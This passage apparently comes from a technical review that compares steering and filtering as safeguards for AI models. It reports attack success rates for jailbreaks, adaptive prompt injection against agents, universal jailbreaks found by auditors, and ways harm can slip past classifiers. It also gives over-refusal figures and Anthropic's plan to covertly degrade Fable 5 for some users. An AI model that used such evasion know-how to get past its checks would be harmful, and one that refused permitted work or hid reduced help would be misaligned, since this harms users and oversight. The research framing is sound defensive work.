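They conclude that safety requires access to the model's architecture and weights. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), a later version of the paper, adds that government auditors should have such access. The main theorem supports a narrower conclusion, because a copy of the weights wouldn't help a filter that still had too little time to solve the puzzle. The model's intermediate results might help, since the model has to unlock the message before acting on it. An activation probe can read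 those results with almost no extra computation, though it would still have to recognise what they mean.

The 2026 version also tested two real filters on 1,097 attack prompts, using three language models altered to answer harmful questions. Llama Guard let through 34% of the prompts and then 59% to 67% of the resulting answers, so 20% to 23% of the attempts passed both checks. With Shield Gemma, 66% to 71% passed both. Some of the answers that passed may have been harmless, since the test counted everything the filter let through. The results also provide little evidence about the theorem, because Llama Guard had 8 billion parameters and one of the models it guarded had 3 billion, so its errors with that model cannot be due to the filter being weaker than the model.

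### When more attempts stop helping

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) look for a limit that does not depend on cryptography alone. Their filters may query the model at most q times per prompt before releasing an answer. The simplest such filter is best-of-N with N = q and a keyword list as the scorer.

| Model | q = 1 | q = 16 | q = 64 |
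|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion parameters | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super, 70 billion | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Each percentage is the share of released answers that counted as harmful. Dutt and colleagues use the term "harm floor" for the level at which the decline slows. They argue that safety training makes harmful answers rarer but never impossible, so a filter with a fixed number of queries cannot remove them all.

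The experiment is weak evidence for a general floor. If each answer from the smallest model had an independent 42% chance of being harmful, a perfect scorer choosing among 16 would release a harmful one less than once in a million prompts. The levelling off must therefore come from prompts that nearly always produce harmful answers, from harm the keywords miss, or from both. A filter that could refuse would solve the first problem, but these filters had to choose an answer. The harm labels also came from keywords, not people.

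The proofs are only sketches. The claimed lower limit on the harm rate can apply only to filters that must release one of the model's answers, because a filter that refused every request would have a harm rate of zero. One sketch gives a lower limit proportional to d/m, where d measures how complicated the harmful category is and m is the number of queries. That limit falls toward zero as m grows, so it sets a minimum harm rate only for a fixed number of queries.

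### The same limits on steering

Steering with an outside scorer fails in the same place as filtering with it. *Immune*, a method described in *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025), gives each possible next token y the score

log p(y | text so far) + λ·R(text so far, y)

where R is a separate model's judgment of how safe the continuation is. Suppose the base model would continue harmfully 30% of the time and harmlessly 70% of the time, and R cannot tell the two apart. Both get the same bonus, so the shares stay at 30% and 70% for every λ. The same goes for copying particles or following a gradient, because these methods also act only on differences in the score.

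If a scorer cannot detect a harm, neither steering nor filtering can use it to avoid that harm. Gradient guidance can do worse than a filter even without an attacker, because the sampler itself may exploit the scorer's errors. Ball and colleagues' conclusion about internals favors methods that use the model's own computation, including both the activation probe, which stops an answer, and activation steering, which changes it.

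A scorer that does recognise the harm may still require too much computation to use at every step. Qiu and colleagues tested several defences of Llama 3 8B against attacks, giving each the same amount of computation and using scorers based on Llama Guard 3 1B. Beam search keeps several unfinished texts and extends the ones that score best, while tree search also explores what might follow. The table shows attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests.

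| Method | HEx-PHI | Ai2 Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 89.7% | 66.0% |
| Tree search | 79.4% | 43.5% |
| Beam search | 75.8% | 41.5% |
| Best-of-N | 58.2% | 28.5% |
| Saffron-1 | 40.9% | 17.5% |

Best-of-N beat both older forms of steering because it calls the scorer only once per finished answer, while they call it K times at every step to compare K possible next tokens. Saffron-1 is a beam search with a redesigned scorer that rates every possible next token in a single call. On HEx-PHI, it reached an attack success rate of about 40% with a third of the computation that best-of-N needed. But that rate is still high, the answers were at most 32 tokens long, and the attack was a standard one that nobody had adapted to the safeguard.

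### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Tests with a fixed set of attacks usually make a safeguard look stronger than it is, because its developers can adjust it until it stops every attack in the set. A real attacker will look for attacks outside the set and can keep trying until one works.

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the safeguard works and searches for ways past it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-tested published safeguards for language models this way. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The unsafe-image rates under adversarial prompts came from fixed sets of prompts, not adaptive tests, so they may be too low.

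*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap for agents that read untrusted text. Attacks rarely succeeded against some safeguards on 420 fixed cases, but adaptive attacks on those safeguards succeeded up to 50% of the time. Part of that gap may come from the choice of cases, because the adaptive attacks used only 40 cases, selected because they were vulnerable.

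To test safeguards adaptively, *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a new attacking model from scratch for each combination of model and safeguard. The attacker practises on 15 kinds of forbidden request and is then tested on 85 others, which shows whether it has found a general weakness. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls for both new attacks and renewed attacks on the finished safeguard, and warns that the results depend on the attacker's budget. A success rate therefore means little unless researchers also report how many attempts or hours the attack took.

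Some safeguards are difficult to attack adaptively within a limited budget. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) identifies the one safeguard for which this was true, rather than presenting its result as equivalent to the others'. *The Attacker Moves Second* also recommends including human attackers, as Anthropic did. Every test should also measure ordinary usefulness, because a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

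Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, applied most of these requirements to a comparison of steering and filtering. The threat was indirect prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains instructions meant for the software agent that reads it. CounterSteer changes the model's activations h at every token of such outside text to

‖h‖·(h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

In this formula, d is a direction associated with following injected instructions, σ is the typical spread of activations along d, and α sets the strength. The division and multiplication keep the length of h unchanged. The filters in the comparison try to detect injected instructions in the text the agent reads, so the study does not test a check on the agent's finished actions.

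On a fixed set of 180 cases with the model gpt-oss-20b, attacks succeeded 48% of the time without a safeguard, 21% with the filter PromptGuard-2 and 9% with CounterSteer. Russinovich then used a program that rewrote its attacks up to six times against the running agent. It succeeded 67% of the time without a safeguard and 17.5% with CounterSteer, while PromptGuard-2 hardly helped. On a second model, Qwen3-30B, CounterSteer reduced the program's success rate from 73% to 19%.

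Rewriting attacks helped little against CounterSteer, possibly because it has no yes-or-no detection to evade. The program's starting attacks succeeded 14.7% of the time, and rewriting them added only 2.8 points. Even when the attacker knew the exact steering direction and strength, only 2 of 52 attacks worked, while 22 of the same 52 texts worked on the unprotected model.

With CounterSteer, gpt-oss-20b completed about 91% as many harmless tasks as without it, while PromptGuard-2 caused no loss. Two stricter filters, PIGuard and a detector based on the language model DeBERTa, let through fewer of the fixed attacks than CounterSteer did, but the agent completed only 58% as many harmless tasks with PIGuard and 47% as many with the DeBERTa detector.

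The steering was much weaker against attacks that only changed a detail in a legitimate action, such as the recipient of a payment. Russinovich tried 24 wordings of each attack on 18 cases. When the attacks tried to make the agent use a different tool, 0.7% of attempts succeeded, and the steering failed at least once in 3 of the 18 cases. Independent attempts would produce about the same number of failures, since 1 − 0.993²⁴ is 15.5%, or about 2.8 cases. When the attacks only changed a detail, 30% of attempts succeeded and the steering failed in 13 cases. SecAlign, which retrains the model instead of steering it, failed in only one of those 18 cases, though its training had included similar kinds of wording.

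## Combining steering and filtering in one system

A system can steer its samples and still check every finished output. Developers can determine in advance whether doing both is worthwhile by making a few measurements.

### An order of choices

A filter alone is a good starting point because it leaves the outputs it releases unchanged, whereas steering can alter good outputs too. The next step is to measure how often the base model's outputs are acceptable for each kind of request. If 95% are acceptable, resampling takes 1.05 draws on average, so steering could barely reduce the number of draws. The average rises to 3.3 draws if 30% are acceptable and 50 if 2% are.

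The next step is to test the scorer on unfinished samples. This involves saving the state of many runs at several points, having the base model complete each state several times, and comparing the share of acceptable completions with the scorer's forecast. Early stopping only needs the scorer to rank the states correctly, while guidance and particle methods need its forecasts to be roughly accurate in value. A scorer that works only on finished outputs is suitable only for filtering.

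Then fix the delay the user or the robot can tolerate. A robot that replans every fifth of a second and needs a tenth of a second per sample has time for two draws in a row. For text, the delay also determines what a filter can do with a failed answer. Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025), in *PLLuM*, describe a guard for a family of Polish language models that works in two modes:

- In whole-answer mode, the guard waits for the complete answer and runs all its checks. If one fails, it can ask the model to revise the answer, check the new version and only then send it.
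- In streaming mode, it checks each sentence and sends it at once. It cannot revise what it has already sent, so it ends the answer at the first violation and sends a refusal.

The guard combines word lists with classifiers for harmful, erotic and aggressive text. On 1,600 test items, it correctly handled 92% of the disallowed items and about 95% of the allowed ones. Repair adds a risk because the guard applies the same checks to the revised answer. A revision can pass if the model rewords the harm in a way the classifiers miss instead of removing it.

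The fourth choice is whether the system needs a guarantee. If even one failure is unacceptable and a program can test for it, the last step has to be a hard check that falls back to a safe default, such as braking. If only a learned scorer can recognise the failure, no combination of methods gives a guarantee, and developers can only measure how often failures get through.

Steering is worth adding only after that, and only where filtering uses too many resources or blocks too much. Guo and Kavraki's task, in which a robot arm had to pass a box, is a good candidate because the safe-stop filter prevented every collision but hardly raised the success rate. Placing that filter after steering should prevent the few collisions that remained with steering and keep most of the extra successes, though a cautious filter would also stop some plans that would have missed the box.

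### What steering adds to a filter

The filter from the earlier example misses 10% of unsafe outputs and wrongly blocks 2% of safe ones. Of 1,000 outputs from the base model, 50 are unsafe, and adding steering reduces this to 10. The table shows the results for two cases. In the first, the filter still misses 10% of the unsafe outputs that remain. In the second, steering prevents only unsafe outputs that the filter would have caught anyway.

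| System | Unsafe before filter | Unsafe and released | Unsafe share of releases | All blocked outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 50 | 5 | 0.53% | 64 |
| With steering, 10% missed | 10 | 1 | 0.10% | 29 |
| With steering, complete overlap | 10 | 5 | 0.51% | 25 |

With complete overlap, the filter's five misses are still there. They now make up half of the ten remaining unsafe outputs, so its miss rate has risen from 10% to 50%. Let r be the base model's unsafe share, m the filter's original miss rate, and b the share of the filter's misses that steering prevents. The number of unsafe releases per output is then

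r·m·(1 − b)

This formula does not include the total number of unsafe outputs that steering prevents, so steering can remove 80% of unsafe outputs without reducing the number that reach users. Steering still helps in that case because the system blocks 25 outputs instead of 64, which means fewer refusals and retries.

Steering and filtering are most likely to overlap when they use the same scorer, because both then miss the same harms. Gradient guidance can even make b negative by moving an output just past the filter's threshold without making it safe. Ranking guided samples with the scorer that guided them has the same weakness.

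Steering and filtering should therefore use different scorers. A robot could steer by distance to an obstacle and filter by reachability analysis. A language model could steer along a direction in its own activations and filter finished answers with a separate classifier. But even separate classifiers may have learned the same mistakes if they were trained on the same labels. To measure b, developers need a third judge, preferably people, to label outputs from the same requests with and without steering, because the filter's own scores don't reveal which bad outputs it missed.

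### Overlap in deployed systems

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives a real example of overlap. The image generator has an instant mode and a thinking mode, which reasons about the request first. OpenAI trained the thinking mode to turn forbidden requests into safe pictures. This training changes the base model rather than steering it, but the same calculation applies.

In both modes, one set of classifiers checks the prompt and a separate reasoning model checks the finished image. OpenAI tested the modes on prompts written to produce forbidden images, and set the checks to record what they would have blocked instead of blocking it.

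| Mode | Images | Unsafe | Caught by either check | Missed | Missed, share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 3,112 | 685 (22.0%) | 658 (96.1%) | 27 | 0.87% |
| Thinking | 6,944 | 464 (6.7%) | 406 (87.5%) | 58 | 0.84% |

The thinking mode produced 70% fewer unsafe images, but the share that would have reached the user hardly changed. If the checks had missed the same proportion as in instant mode, about 18 unsafe images would have got through instead of 58. The training apparently prevented mostly images that the checks would have caught. An automated grader decided which images were unsafe, so these figures exclude any harm that both the grader and the checks overlooked.

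Two checks can also overlap with each other. If their errors were independent, the share of cases that both miss would be the product of their separate miss rates. The next table compares that product with the actual share. It includes two tests from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes a family of language models. The "both miss" figures for GPT-5.6 assume that the system card's overall detection rate counts a conversation as caught if either check flagged it.

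| System | Prompt check misses | Output check misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0, instant | 22.8% | 12.7% | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Images 2.0, thinking | 52.2% | 23.1% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6, biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6, cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

The image generator's two checks made nearly independent errors. In the language models' cybersecurity test, checking the prompt as well as the answer caught less than one additional case in a hundred. A likely reason for the difference is that the image generator uses different models for the two checks, while GPT-5.6 uses the same monitoring system for prompts and answers. The tests also differ in difficulty, and some borderline conversations may be hard to judge from either the prompt or the answer.

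OpenAI does try to avoid shared errors elsewhere. It trains GPT-5.6 to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from training the classifiers, and says it does so to make the safeguards less likely to fail together.

Breaking results down by content type can show where steering would help. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, about 90% of adversarial prompts for sexual images led to an unsafe picture with the larger of two new models, but the safeguards blocked all but 0.5%. For violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, only 13% of prompts led to an unsafe picture, but 2.9% led to one that reached the user, so the safeguards let through more than a fifth of the unsafe pictures. Steering would therefore mainly reduce the number of blocks for sexual images, while for wrongdoing it could reduce unsafe releases, provided its scorer detected what the existing checks miss.

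### Layers and their wrongful blocks

Video gives a filter more kinds of material to check. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a video and sound generator whose safeguards check the prompt before generation and then the frames, the audio transcript and a written description of the scene. OpenAI tested the output checks on videos from a version of the model without safety training. Depending on the category, the checks blocked from 95.1% (violence and gore) to 99.7% (self-harm) of unsafe videos, and wrongly blocked from 0.9% (extremism) to 5.4% (self-harm) of harmless ones.

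The self-harm check caught the largest share of unsafe videos but also wrongly blocked the largest share of harmless ones. If 1% of the videos it checked were unsafe, it would block about 53 harmless videos for every 10 unsafe ones. The test videos came from adversarial prompts, so the check probably blocks harmless videos less often in ordinary use.

The two larger GPT-5.6 models also have classifiers that read the model's activations as it writes, much like the probe in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++. When a classifier raises an alarm in a high-risk field, the system pauses the text while another check assesses whether it is harmful, then resumes or ends the answer. A false alarm therefore delays the answer briefly instead of blocking it.

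In every round of testing, experts at the UK AI Security Institute got past these layers with universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests, often within hours, though they could see the monitor's reasoning and exact rules. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before release, but the institute expected to find similar ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later model with the same layers and stronger safety training. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, found that the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for the largest GPT-5.6 model. It also wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Astra also has a monitor that checks for actions the user did not authorise. The monitor runs alongside the agent instead of holding back each action, which avoids delay, but harm can occur before it pauses the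 task. OpenAI warned users in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

Anthropic accepted a much higher rate of wrongful blocks when it released Claude Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at first and sent them to a less capable model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent testing, the safeguards lowered Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93% to 56%. A test of longer tasks shows that passing a request to a weaker model can reduce performance less than refusing it. The pass rate was 17.6% on diverted tasks and 22.8% on those Fable 5 completed itself, although the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

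Steering looks most attractive when a filter blocks this much, because steering could remove only the dangerous part of an answer. But the user may never notice that anything was removed.

### Auditing a steered output

Anthropic tried this kind of steering in June 2026. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the company's plan to make Fable 5 less effective at helping people develop advanced language models. The methods included changing the prompt, adding directions to the activations and adjusting a small part of the weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and did not intend to tell affected users.

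After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised. Willison reports that it switched to passing such requests visibly to an older model and giving API customers a reason. In its announcement, reposted as *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower and cause few false positives. Invisibility is an advantage against attackers, but it also prevents users who are wrongly affected from reporting the error.

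Developers need to label a random sample of released outputs to find out whether steering has made them safer, because the number of blocked outputs does not show this. In the worked example, blocks fell less when steering made releases safer (from 64 to 29) than when it did not (from 64 to 25). In a sample of 3,000 released outputs, developers would expect about three unsafe outputs in the first case and fifteen in the second.

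They also need to know what the base model would have produced without steering. For each steered output, a useful log would record:

- the request, and the versions of the base model, scorer and filter
- the starting noise and the seed for all later random draws
- the steering method, its strength and the steps or tokens at which it acted
- the total size of the corrections, such as the sum that Gadginmath and colleagues use to bound the departure from the base model
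- the scores before and after steering, and the filter's verdict
- whether the system told the user.

An auditor who has the noise and seed can regenerate an image or a robot plan without steering and compare it with the steered version. Suppose the auditor does this for 1,000 requests and finds the following.

| Without steering | Acceptable with steering | Unsafe with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 948 | 2 |
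| Unsafe | 42 | 8 |

Steering prevented 42 unsafe outputs, missed eight and caused two. The other 948 outputs were acceptable with or without steering. They correspond to a filter's false alarms, so the auditor should check whether steering made them worse.

A single rerun is less informative for text, because one different word can change the rest of the answer. The auditor can instead generate many answers with and without steering and compare how often each kind of problem occurs. OpenAI does something similar before releasing a model. For GPT-5.6, it took past conversations with the previous model, had the new one rewrite the last answer and labelled the results automatically. To check the method, OpenAI simulated the previous model and compared the estimates with that model's real rates. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and by more for rare problems.

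Such a log can conflict with privacy. OpenAI promises some customers that it will not retain their data, so it cannot always explain in detail why Astra's monitor stopped a task. A service with the same promise could still record the steering strength, the scores and the software versions, but nobody could reproduce the unsteered output without the request. The service could instead run the comparison on test requests, or on conversations from users who have agreed to it.
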